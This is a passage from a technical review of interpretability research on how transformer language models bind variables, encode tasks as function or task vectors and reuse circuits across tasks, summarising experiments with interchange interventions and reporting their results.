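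Later studies describe the labels as marking order, such as "first" or "second" in the list. This is compatible with the test that moved the names, because the vectors already contained the labels when the researchers changed the position information.

### Learning to follow a chain of assignments

To see how binding develops, Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a 12-layer transformer on short programs (*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, 2025). Each program has 16 assignments, such as b = 8 or q = b, and a final line naming a variable whose value the network must output. If the program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the last line names z, the network has to follow three assignments to reach 8. Such chains are one to four assignments long. The programs also contain distractor chains, some of which branch off from the one the network must follow.

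For the first 800 training steps, accuracy was about 12%, close to chance for ten digits, because the network had learned only that the answer is a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the network learned two heuristics: answer with the number on line 1, or with the number on line 2 if that line assigned one. These often worked because the procedure that generated the programs tended to put the start of a long chain near the top. At this stage, the network got over 90% of programs right when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% when it was on line 2. Accuracy began rising again around step 14,000 and eventually passed 99.9% on unseen programs, regardless of where the answer was or how long the chain was.

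The researchers traced the finished mechanism with interchange interventions. In the example, they might replace one vector at a time with its counterpart from a program where b = 3 instead of 8. If the output changed to 3, that vector was carrying the value.

When the answer came after line 2, the network passed the value along the chain. Attention heads in layers 6 and 7 copied the 8 to the b in "q = b". Heads in layers 7 to 9 copied it to the q in "z = q" and to later links, and heads in layer 11 moved it to the final position. One head in layer 8 handled both the second and third links, so the network did not have an entirely separate part for each. The trace became weaker as chains got longer, so part of the mechanism for four-step programs remains unexplained.

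Wu and colleagues also found that the network represented numbers and variable names largely separately. They reduced the vectors to 256 components and picked the 10 that best predicted the number and the 26 that best predicted the name. Replacing only the number components had the expected effect on the answer in 92% of cases, and replacing only the name components did in 87%.

The network built its general mechanism on top of the early heuristics and kept using the one for line 1. When the answer was on line 1, the number still went straight to the final position after the first layer, and interventions there succeeded more than 80% of the time throughout the rest of training. The network followed the chain only when this shortcut would have failed. The line-2 heuristic was active only early in training. In the modular-addition networks, training removed the memorized answers once the general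 circuit had formed, but this network still used a heuristic on the programs where it worked, even after reaching near-perfect accuracy.

### Looking back with a pointer

Language models learn binding from ordinary text, and they have to process information before the question about it appears. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism suited to this, called a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside content that may be useful later. The other, the pointer, goes to the position where the model will use that content. An attention head then matches the pointer with the address and copies the content to the pointer's position. The small network that joined variable lookup to addition did much the same, with one copy of "b" beside 17 and another at the equals sign.

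Prakash and colleagues studied Llama-3-70B on stories in which, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. The question is what Carla believes her container holds. The model labels each character, container and drink by its order, and it answers with two lookbacks:

1. The labels for Carla and her container, both "second", lead to the drink that carries copies of the same labels. The model retrieves that drink's own label, which is also "second".
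2. The model uses this label to find the drink itself and retrieves "coffee".

The label retrieved in step 1 is an intermediate variable, so the researchers tested whether they could replace it. They wrote another story in which Carla came first and the drinks were new, so that the correct answer was "tea". They saved the vector at the last position of this prompt and inserted it at the same position in the original run. When they inserted it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the vector already contained the answer. When they inserted it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. Beer was the first drink in the original story, so the inserted vector must have carried the label "first" instead of a particular drink.

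This is strong evidence for a pointer, because moving an answer between runs could not have produced "beer". The researchers also found the addresses. When they swapped the vectors at the two drinks' positions for those from a story that told the same events in the opposite order, the answer changed from coffee to beer. The effect was strongest between layers 33 and 38.

However, all these stories had two characters and two drinks. "First" and "second" are easy to tell apart, and a method that works for two items may fail for twenty.

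### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists and found that position alone was no longer enough. They identified three ways a model can retrieve a bound word. Suppose the prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"

With positional retrieval, the model finds that Tim is in the fourth pair and takes the food from that pair. With lexical retrieval, it uses the name "Tim" to find the pair that contains it. With reflexive retrieval, it uses a pointer to the answer word itself, which an earlier step has looked up.

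A transformer needs reflexive retrieval, or something like it, to answer the question "Who loves tea?" Attention can only read backwards, so the vector at "Tim" can't contain any information about "tea", which comes later. Searching for a name tagged with "tea" would therefore fail. But the vector at "tea" can hold a pointer to "Tim", which the model can retrieve and then follow to the name.

In normal use, all three methods give the same answer. To tell them apart, the researchers ran the model on a second prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They saved the vector at the last position, from a layer just before the model retrieves the answer, and put it into the run on the first prompt. The model's answer then depends on which information it uses from the vector.

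| What the model uses | Content of the inserted vector | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The second pair | jam |
| The word in the question | Ann | ale |
| The pointer to the answer | pie | pie |
| Nothing from the inserted vector | None | tea |

The researchers tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They designed ten binding tasks, ran two of them on every model, and ran all ten on two of the models. In lists of 20 groups, the positional signal controlled the answer at the beginning and end but explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one the positional signal indicated, so the signal still had an effect but was imprecise.

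The other two methods helped make up for this. In groups of three words, the models relied mainly on the reflexive pointer when the answer came first, mainly on lexical retrieval when it came last, and on both when it was in the middle.

As in other swaps, the inserted vector might already have contained the finished answer, "pie", instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by changing the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, a word missing from the first prompt. If the vector had contained the finished answer, the model should have output "cod", but it didn't. The same replacement one layer later, after retrieval, did produce "cod", so the model was able to output a word missing from the prompt. The vector at the earlier layer must therefore have contained a pointer whose target was missing from the first prompt.

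They then combined the methods in a formula for the score of each group i in the list:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex × [i = l] + w_ref × [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. N is a bell curve centred on p. Its width σ changes with p, so the curve can be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w set the strength of each signal, and the lexical and reflexive weights also vary along the list.

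The researchers fitted the formula to 70% of the 8,000 possible combinations of p, l and r and kept the rest for validation and testing. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on one task, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's output probabilities, where 1 means identical. Predictions from position alone scored 0.44. This was below the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability, because a rule that always predicts a single group matches poorly when the model spreads its answers over several.

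Removing terms from the formula supported the account of when each signal matters. Without the lexical term, agreement stayed at 0.94 when the answer came first in its group but fell to 0.75 when it came last. Without the reflexive term, agreement was 0.69 when the answer came first and 0.92 when it came last.

The 95% agreement measures how well the formula predicts the effects of replacing vectors, not how often the model answers correctly. Because the formula is a sum of independent terms, it can't represent interactions between signals, such as the reflexive signal suppressing the lexical one when the two indicated nearby groups.

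Real documents have other text between the facts, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences. The results were broadly similar at first, but the lexical signal weakened as the filler grew. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest that this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

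### Order and word identity inside attention

If both signals guide retrieval, they should be visible in the attention heads that do the reading. A head gives each earlier position a score by taking the dot product of a query and a key, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, used this to split the score into parts:

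query · key = (order part of query) · key + (word part of query) · key + (remainder of query) · key

They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, on prompts that listed nine objects in nine boxes and then asked which box held one of them. To find the order signal, they compared how queries and keys varied together in two cases: when the box and the object in the question had the same place in the list, and when their places differed. They found the word signal with a similar comparison in which they changed the object in the question. The order signal usually took up two or three dimensions and the word signal nine or ten.

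The researchers then swapped these parts between the keys of the correct box and another box. Swapping either the order parts or the word parts moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. Some of the score remained unexplained, and the method can't identify what accounts for it because researchers have to specify in advance which features to look for.

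Lee and colleagues selected heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time and measured changes in attention. But a head's attention pattern can be a poor guide to its importance for the answer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that in one small model, OLMoE, the heads that mattered most for a binding task attended to the previous token. Removing them lowered accuracy by 37.6 percentage points. The heads that the researchers had selected for attending to the bound value were not the main mechanism.

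The mixture of signals also varies with the model's design. Every model that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested encodes position the same way in all its attention layers, using rotary encoding (RoPE). Many newer models vary the encoding between layers. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) compared 22 models and found that positional retrieval had the largest share in all 13 models with the uniform design, while lexical or reflexive retrieval had the largest share in all nine with a varied design. The positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

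Those models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also compared small models that shared the same training settings. One had rotary encoding in every layer. Another had it in the layers that attend to a short stretch of text but not in those that attend to the whole prompt. The ratio of positional to other retrieval was 0.30 in the first and 0.14 in the second. A probe identified an item's place in the list 94.8% of the time in the first model and 82.7% in the second, but identified the paired object about 99% of the time in both. Weaker information about order is therefore a plausible reason for the shift.

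Which mixture works better depends on the task. The uniform model was better at picking one item from several with similar names. When the names shared two of their four words, it scored 84.6%, compared with 57.4% for the other model. When the task was to return every value stored under a name, the uniform model scored 35.0% and the other model scored 80.8%.

### Changing a binding after it has formed

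The value tied to a name can change, as when a program reassigns a variable or a character in a story moves an object. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the prompt then tells the model to swap their contents. The model could update its record of both boxes as soon as it reads the instruction, or it could keep the original record and account for the swap when it answers. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found evidence for the second method in Gemma and Llama models.

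On their account, R and the rabbit keep label 0, and S and the sock keep label 1. When the question is about R, the model changes the label it looks up from 0 to 1 and retrieves the sock from the sentence that first mentioned it. Consistent with this, information about the sock went directly from that sentence to the answer. Replacing the vector at the end of the swap instruction also had less effect than replacing the one just before the answer. If the model had updated every box by then, replacing the earlier vector should have had about as much effect.

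In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, a circuit of 38 of the 672 attention heads answered 89% of questions correctly when the other heads were ablated. The intact model answered 100% correctly, and random sets of 38 heads answered 34%. The researchers then changed only where some of the circuit's heads read from, using attention patterns from a prompt that listed R and S in the opposite order. Changing one group of heads this way strongly raised the score of "rabbit", the object at the new location. A control in which only the objects differed had almost no effect, so these heads select a location and don't carry the object's name.

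Oh and Demberg also swapped labels within this group, much as Feng and Steinhardt had swapped whole vectors. Changing the label in the query switched the heads' main focus to the other label in 47% of cases, and changing it in the keys did so in 31%. When they changed both, so that the query and keys matched again, the focus switched in 12% of cases, close to the 6% for a random change. In the Llama models, changing the query had little effect, and changing both didn't cancel out. Those models appear to carry the binding information mainly in the keys, so the same explanation fits them less well.

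The experiments on the circuit used a single swap, lettered boxes and objects with one-token names. The researchers also assumed that labels combine with other information by addition. The general route from the first mention of the object to the answer held up with more boxes and an irrelevant second swap, but the researchers haven't tested the circuit on longer sequences of changes.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied longer sequences in which the prompt puts objects into boxes, removes them or moves them. They trained probes on the vector just before the answer in CodeLlama-13B. The probes were nearly 90% accurate at predicting whether an object was in the box the prompt asked about, but less than 30% accurate at predicting which box each mentioned object was in. The model seemed to collect the relevant information once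 the question was clear, without keeping an up-to-date record of every box.

The model handled removal more crudely. When the prompt removed a jar from Box 2, the model attached a tag to the word "jar" that made it less likely to name a jar for any box. Erasing the tag at that word brought the jar back into the answer, but erasing the corresponding information at the box number did not. The test set had only one of each object, so removing the jar from every box always gave the right result.

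Tang, Zhao and colleagues realized that this shortcut should fail in predictable cases. For example, if a hat is in Box 3 and the prompt removes a hat from Box 0, Box 3 should still contain its hat. CodeLlama-13B left the hat out 84% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 49% of the time. When both boxes contained a pill and the prompt removed one, CodeLlama wrongly left out the other pill 56% of the time, and Llama did so 27% of the time. When the prompt removed an object and then put it back, Llama almost always answered correctly, but CodeLlama failed 62% of the time. In the hat example, erasing the tag fixed about two-thirds of CodeLlama's errors, which is good evidence that the tag had caused them.

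### Whether this counts as variable binding

In a programming language, a variable's name leads to a location in memory, and the program reads that location the same way whatever value it holds, so any name can go with any value. Programmers also expect lookup to be as reliable for the tenth variable as for the first, and expect a change to one variable not to affect unrelated ones.

Language models separate names from values well. Feng and Steinhardt could swap labels without changing the words, and could reuse labels from one task in another. Prakash and colleagues could redirect a pointer to a drink that was not the answer to either prompt. A model that had only memorized common word pairs would not behave this way.

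Using position doesn't disqualify the models either. A compiler, the software that turns a program into machine instructions, also translates variable names into numbered locations. But a computer reliably returns the contents of the exact location requested, whereas a model's positional signal spreads to neighbouring groups in the middle of a long list. Whether the model then gets the right answer depends on how well the other signals correct the positional one. Lexical retrieval is closer to what a programmer has in mind, since it starts from the name, but models that depend on it can make errors when names are similar.

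Applying a swap only when the question arrives is also acceptable. A program could keep a list of changes, work through it whenever someone reads a variable, and still return correct values. The removal tag is a more serious departure. In a program, it would be a bug if deleting x also deleted y because both held 7.

The network that Wu and colleagues trained comes closest to the programmer's sense. It handled arbitrary pairs of names and numbers, followed references from one variable to another, and almost never made a mistake. But every program it was given had 17 lines, with chains of at most four assignments. The value also moved to later layers as it went along the chain, so the network, which had only 12 layers, couldn't follow arbitrarily long chains this way, whereas an ordinary program can.

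These models therefore seem to bind variables, but with a less exact memory than a computer's and with updates that sometimes affect the wrong variable. Newer models may do better. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that the non-frontier models it examined struggled with a task that probably requires several bindings at a single token, while newer frontier models could do it. The researchers suggest that the newer models have either improved the same mechanism or found a way around its limits.

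## Extracting an operation as a vector and testing whether such vectors combine

A prompt can supply an operation as well as facts. Given "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", a language model usually answers "light", although the prompt doesn't name the task. Learning a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. The model has to work out the operation and carry that information to the position where it answers, so researchers have tried to copy the information from that position as a vector and use it in other prompts. If that works, they can also test whether the vectors for two operations combine into the vector for a third.

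### From examples to a vector

Two groups showed in 2023 that a vector copied from one prompt can make a model perform the same operation in another. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the simpler method. They gave a model examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by "Plum →", and saved the vector at the last arrow from a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the arrow's vector with the saved one. Because the saved vector came from a prompt ending in plum, it could not contain the answer for corn. Across 18 tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they reached with the examples in the prompt. With neither the examples nor the vector, accuracy was 10–20%.

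Hendel and colleagues called these task vectors. Inserting one could override examples that showed a different task. When the examples were of picking the last item of a list but the inserted vector came from prompts for picking the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the operation:

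1. They ran the model on many prompts with correct examples of a task and averaged each head's output at the last position.
2. They ran it again on prompts with shuffled answers. For English to Spanish, to use an example from *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), "dog → perro, cat → gato" might become "dog → gato, cat → perro".
3. In the shuffled run, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
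4. They repeated this for every head and kept those with the largest average effect across tasks. In GPT-J, they kept 10 of the 448 heads.
5. They added up these heads' average outputs for a task. The sum is the task's function vector:

function vector for task t = Σ (average output of head h on task t), over the selected heads h

To test a vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last position of a prompt with no examples. Across six tasks, this raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They counted only items the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so the scores measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words "The word 'x', means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the vector for opposites and 55.2%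 of the time with it.

Finding the heads this way takes many patching runs. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation. It ranks heads by how far their output on a task differs from their usual output, and it needs no shuffled prompts.

### What the vector does

Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector simply makes a set of likely answers more probable. When they applied the final readout to the vector for capitals, the top words were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They then built new vectors that matched only the top 100 words of each original. With the new vectors, accuracy on capitals fell from 83.2% to 58.1%, so a list of likely answers could explain much of that vector's effect. Accuracy on opposites fell from 48.2% to 4.8%.

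Another possibility is that the vector is a fixed shift from the question word to the answer. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) reports that this is roughly true for countries and capitals. But it can't be true for opposites, because the same shift would have to work in both directions:

hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot, so hot + 2v = hot, and v = 0

Todd and colleagues found a similar problem with cyclic tasks. With their vector for "next item", GPT-J answered Monday for Sunday and January for December. A fixed shift can't explain this, because repeating it seven times would have to lead from Monday back to Monday, and a nonzero shift repeated in the same direction never returns to its starting point.

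The vectors also lost most of their effect when Todd and colleagues added them in roughly the last third of the layers. The researchers concluded that a function vector triggers computation in later layers rather than performing the task itself.

### Adding a selection to a transformation

If these vectors work like names, can researchers add them to name a new task? Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for three tasks: copy the first item (Italy), copy the last item (France) and give the capital of the first item (Rome). From these they estimated the vector for a fourth:

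capital of last item ≈ last item + capital of first item − first item

This should work if each vector is the sum of a part that selects an item and a part that determines what to do with it:

(last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy) = last + capital

The estimated vector should then make the model answer "Paris", although none of the examples used to estimate it asked for the capital of a last item. The table compares this composed vector with one extracted directly from examples of the new task, and with the model's accuracy when it sees ten such examples. Unlike the scores above, the scores in the table include items that the model gets wrong even with examples.

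| Task on the last item | GPT-J: examples | Extracted | Composed | Llama 2 70B: examples | Extracted | Composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Capitalize the word | 91% | 64% | 76% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| First letter, capitalized | 75% | 76% | 95% | 67% | 60% | 68% |
| Company behind a product | 35% | 30% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 34% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
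| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% | 98% | 69% | 69% |
| Opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |

Comparing the composed vector with the extracted vector tests the addition. In the larger model, the addition worked very well, with the composed vector doing at least as well as the extracted one on all eight tasks. The comparison with the examples shows how much of the task any such vector captures. The two vectors did equally badly on French translation, capturing very little of the task, so the addition did not cause the poor result.

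The most striking result, the composed vector's 60% on capitals in GPT-J, is less well supported because the composed vector scored only 37% on that task in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. There, the extracted vector scored 73%, and the model scored 86% when given examples.

Every task in the table combines choosing an item with transforming it. Todd and colleagues suggest that this may be why the addition works, since separate mechanisms could handle the two parts. The test doesn't show whether the vectors for two transformations, such as "opposite" and "translate into Spanish", would also add up. Later work doesn't seem to have answered this question for larger models. Lee and Vijayan studied models with up to 32 billion parameters in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026), but all six of their tasks had a single step.

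Vectors of other kinds often interfere when researchers add them. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the vectors for a "concise" and an "expert" tone point in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.45), while those for "casual" and "empathetic" overlap (0.46). Adding such vectors can therefore cancel some traits and exaggerate others.

Another line of work, where the term "task vector" comes from, adds changes to a model's weights. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) found in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* that whether two skills simply add up depends on the prompt as well as the skills. In one merged model, interference was 6.9 points on programming prompts but 0.3 when the same prompts used the format from training.

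### Why adding vectors is not the same as composing functions

Adding vectors gives the same result in either order, but applying functions usually doesn't. Starting from 5, adding 100 and then doubling gives 210, while doubling and then adding 100 gives 110. The sum of a vector for "add 100" and a vector for "double" is the same for both tasks, so the model would have to get the order from something else.

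The list tasks avoid this difficulty because their two operations can be applied in either order. A model could pick the last country, France, and then find its capital, or it could turn every country into its capital and then pick the last one. Khandelwal and Pavlick note that tasks of this kind can have either f(x) or g(x) as the intermediate value. Todd and colleagues measured only the final answers, so they don't know whether the model produced "France" as an intermediate step to "Paris".

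Their results are good evidence that one vector can specify two features of a task independently, but they don't show that one operation received the output of the other. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) makes the related criticism that experiments with function and task vectors don't, by themselves, distinguish a fixed direction for a task from an operation whose effect depends on the input.

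The sum might still make the model compose the two operations, with one part causing it to select France and the other causing a later layer to retrieve France's capital. To find out, researchers would have to look for a representation of France in the middle layers and replace it, as they did with bridge entities. They could also test pairs of operations whose order changes the answer.

### An extra "+1" applied to a finished answer

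Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a task in which one operation does seem to act on the result of another. The prompt gives sums whose answers are all one too high, followed by an unfinished sum. Given "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", for instance, the model should answer 7. All six models they tested could learn this from examples, and the best were nearly perfect with eight examples.

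The researchers traced the extra step in Gemma 2 9B with interchange interventions that isolate the route from one part of the network to another. They propose that the model first computes the ordinary answer to each example, so it predicts 2 after "1+1=", but the example gives 3. One group of attention heads detects the difference at the position of the 3. At the final equals sign, a second group reads from the earlier answers and adds the "+1" to the vector there. A third group, in the last two layers, helps turn the result into an output. The first two groups work together much like the induction heads described earlier, but they seem to copy an operation instead of a token, so the researchers call the mechanism function induction.

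To test the second group, they replaced the outputs of six of its heads with the outputs the same heads produced on a prompt of ordinary sums. Accuracy on the off-by-one task fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. The replacement therefore removed the second operation and left the first intact, as one would expect if the network had separate parts for them.

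Ye and colleagues then treated the heads' outputs as a function vector. Given a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", the model would normally answer 3. Adding the outputs of nine heads (the six plus three weaker ones) made 4 more likely than 3. Each head supplied only part of the operation. For example, one raised the score of the next number, while others lowered the scores of the original number or the number below it.

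The order of the steps is hard to determine from addition alone, because (3 + 3) + 1 equals 3 + (3 + 1). A multiple-choice variant is more informative because its examples always give the letter after the correct one, so the model has to find the correct answer before it can shift it. Replacing the same six heads substantially lowered accuracy on this task, on a cipher that moves letters along the alphabet, and on addition in base 8. The model still got some shifted answers right on the multiple-choice and cipher tasks, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

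The base-8 results show how a reusable operation can become a heuristic. In base 8, 25 + 16 is 43, two more than the ordinary answer of 41. But 60 + 16 is 76 in both systems, so the model must work out when to adjust the ordinary answer. It made an unnecessary adjustment in 7% of the sums that needed none. In the two kinds of sum that needed one, it failed to make the right adjustment 84% and 83% of the time. It seems to have learned something like "add 2" without learning when to apply it.

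In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, these "+1" heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues found all come before layer 20. Ye and colleagues suspect that the model uses the late heads when the operation is a second step. They tested only shifts of this kind and don't claim that the mechanism works for every function. The circuit they found doesn't fully account for the behaviour.

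### Working out a shift and applying it

A model may also have to infer an operation from two items and apply it to a third. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used prompts about an event that runs from January to March, the same length of time as from May to a missing month. To answer July, the model has to infer the two-month shift, which the prompt doesn't state.

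The researchers varied the three months, A, B and C, independently and split the vector at the last position into parts. To isolate what depends on the first two months together, they used the formula:

joint part for A and B = average over C − overall average − part for A alone − part for B alone

In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, this joint part depended mostly on the shift, B − A. Removing the joint part at around layers 15 to 17 sharply lowered accuracy. In later layers, the part that depended on all three months became dominant, and it was arranged according to the answer, C + (B − A). Removing the joint part for A and B at layer 15 prevented this later part from forming, so the shift behaves like an intermediate variable.

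The vectors also contained the differences between B and C and between C and A, which the model doesn't need, and removing them had little effect. Arora and colleagues also report that a shift can transfer between domains, for example from hours to months. This suggests that the model represents the shift somewhat separately from the items it applies to, although all the tasks involved counting around a cycle.

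### What one vector can't represent

Researchers have also studied how a model builds a task vector from its examples. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, proposed that the vector is a weighted blend of the examples and acts like a single example in the new prompt. They proved results for simplified transformers in which one example with input x and output y lets the network estimate the task as a matrix:

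W = y xᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so it turns every input into a multiple of the same vector. Such a matrix generally can't swap two items. If Wx = y and Wy = x, then x and y lie along the same line, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice gives back x, so c² = 1. The swap is therefore possible only if y = x or y = −x.

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with tasks that go in both directions, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C". The model scored 100% with examples in the prompt but 55% with a task vector, which usually produced the right letter but often in the wrong case. When all the examples went in one direction, task vectors scored 91% and 99%. They also did well on copying (98%) and opposites (73%, compared with 83% with examples), which Dong and colleagues interpret as y = x and y = −x, respectively.

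The predicted failures did occur, but the rank-one argument can't apply literally to real models, because a rank-one matrix also couldn't turn France into Paris and Japan into Tokyo, and task vectors handle that task well. The later, nonlinear layers must add something that the simplified theory leaves out. Some two-way tasks were hard even with examples. When the direction of translation between English and French varied, the model scored 54% with examples and 35% with the vector.

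Dong and colleagues also inserted a separate vector at every arrow in a prompt that contained examples. With four examples in the prompt, this raised a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the two-way tasks only from 70.4% to 72.5%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found support for the idea that the vector is a blend. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, they extracted a function vector from each example separately by preventing the last position from attending to the other examples. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 in their main model, Gemma 2 2B. Adding the sum to a prompt without examples recovered most of the original vector's effect.

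The weights depend partly on how informative the examples are. "Put → put" could mean "give the past tense" or "copy the word", but "go → went" rules out copying. In one past-tense task, the clear examples received 32% of the relevant heads' attention to examples when the examples couldn't attend to one another, and 61% when they could. Interventions showed that letting the examples attend to one another improved the vector mainly by changing where the heads attended, and less consistently by changing the information they took from each example. But these sums combine evidence about one operation, and Wang and colleagues leave compositional reasoning to future work.

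Some tasks don't fit into one vector even when the model can do them. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Vectors taken after more examples worked better for 12 of 14 simple tasks, but not for counting the colours or counting the fruits in a short list. Even after 32 examples, vectors for the two counting tasks recovered less than half the accuracy the models reached when given the examples. When a task chained several subtasks, the models relied on information spread over more token positions.

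Li and colleagues also found that a probe could identify the task almost anywhere in the prompt, but that vectors that could trigger the task formed only at certain positions, especially the colon just before an answer.

Negation is a basic linguistic operation that applies to part of a sentence. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted function and task vectors for two steps in understanding negation. In "I do not call customer service often", the first step is to find "not" and the second is to find its scope, "call customer service often". On sentences the models got right with ten examples, vectors for the first step reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Vectors for the second step reached 0% to 50%, depending on the model and the answer format.

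The models may have succeeded at finding "not" without much understanding of negation. With ten examples, they scored 62.0% and 64.3% on the full test set, while a simple baseline meant to check for heuristics scored 64.7%. The failure on scope is also hard to interpret. Some formats required the model to write out several words, which may be difficult to trigger with one vector. But in GPT-J the vectors also had little effect when the model only had to give the last word of the scope, so answer length can't be the whole explanation.

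## Testing whether different tasks use the same circuits

If a network has one set of parts for adding, it should use that set for both "6 + 8 =" and "What month is six months after August?" To test a prediction like this, researchers find a circuit for each task and count the parts that the circuits share. They ablate each circuit in turn and measure the damage to both tasks. For comparison, they also ablate an equal number of randomly chosen parts of the same types.

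If removing the circuit a model uses to calculate months also stops it from doing sums, the shared part could be an adder or something that every task needs. Researchers can test this with a third task that doesn't involve addition, such as naming the capital of France. The model should still be able to do that task only if the shared part is an adder.

### Two tasks in GPT-2

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early language model. In one, the model completes a text such as "Ann and Bob went out. Bob gave a ring to" with the name that occurs only once. In the other, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must give the pencil's colour.

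Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit for the name task in 2022, in a smaller version of GPT-2. Some heads detect that "Bob" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then steer later heads, called mover heads, away from the repeated name, and the mover heads copy the name that remains. Merullo and colleagues found a similar circuit for the colour task. Heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, three other heads carry this information to the last position, and mover heads copy the colour. The two circuits contain 32 different heads between them, and 25 of these (78%) are in both.

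Other pairs of circuits overlapped much less. A circuit for completing a range of years shared 22% of its parts with the colour circuit and 17% with the name circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities shared 25% with each.

GPT-2 Medium always answered the colour question with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The three inhibition heads were active, but they spread their effect over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same to a fourth head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

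The researchers had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so the repair doesn't show that GPT-2 was close to solving the task. The fourth head also directly affects the wrong answers' scores. Changing only the three inhibition heads was more informative. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, just as they attend less to the repeated name in the other task. This is good evidence that the inhibition heads affect the mover heads in the same way in both tasks.

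The overlap was smaller in larger models. Among the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of GPT-2 XL's top ten heads for the name task did the same job in the colour task, though they weren't in the top ten for that task, so counting shared top heads can miss a method that both tasks use.

### Circuits that overlap whatever the task

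It can also suggest that tasks share a method when they don't. Li and Subramani tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every part of the model by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that made the top 10% in at least half of its examples. The researchers did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. They then calculated three measures:

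reuse = average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost when the task's own circuit is removed − average accuracy lost when another task's circuit is removed

Jaccard overlap = number of parts in both circuits ÷ number of parts in either circuit

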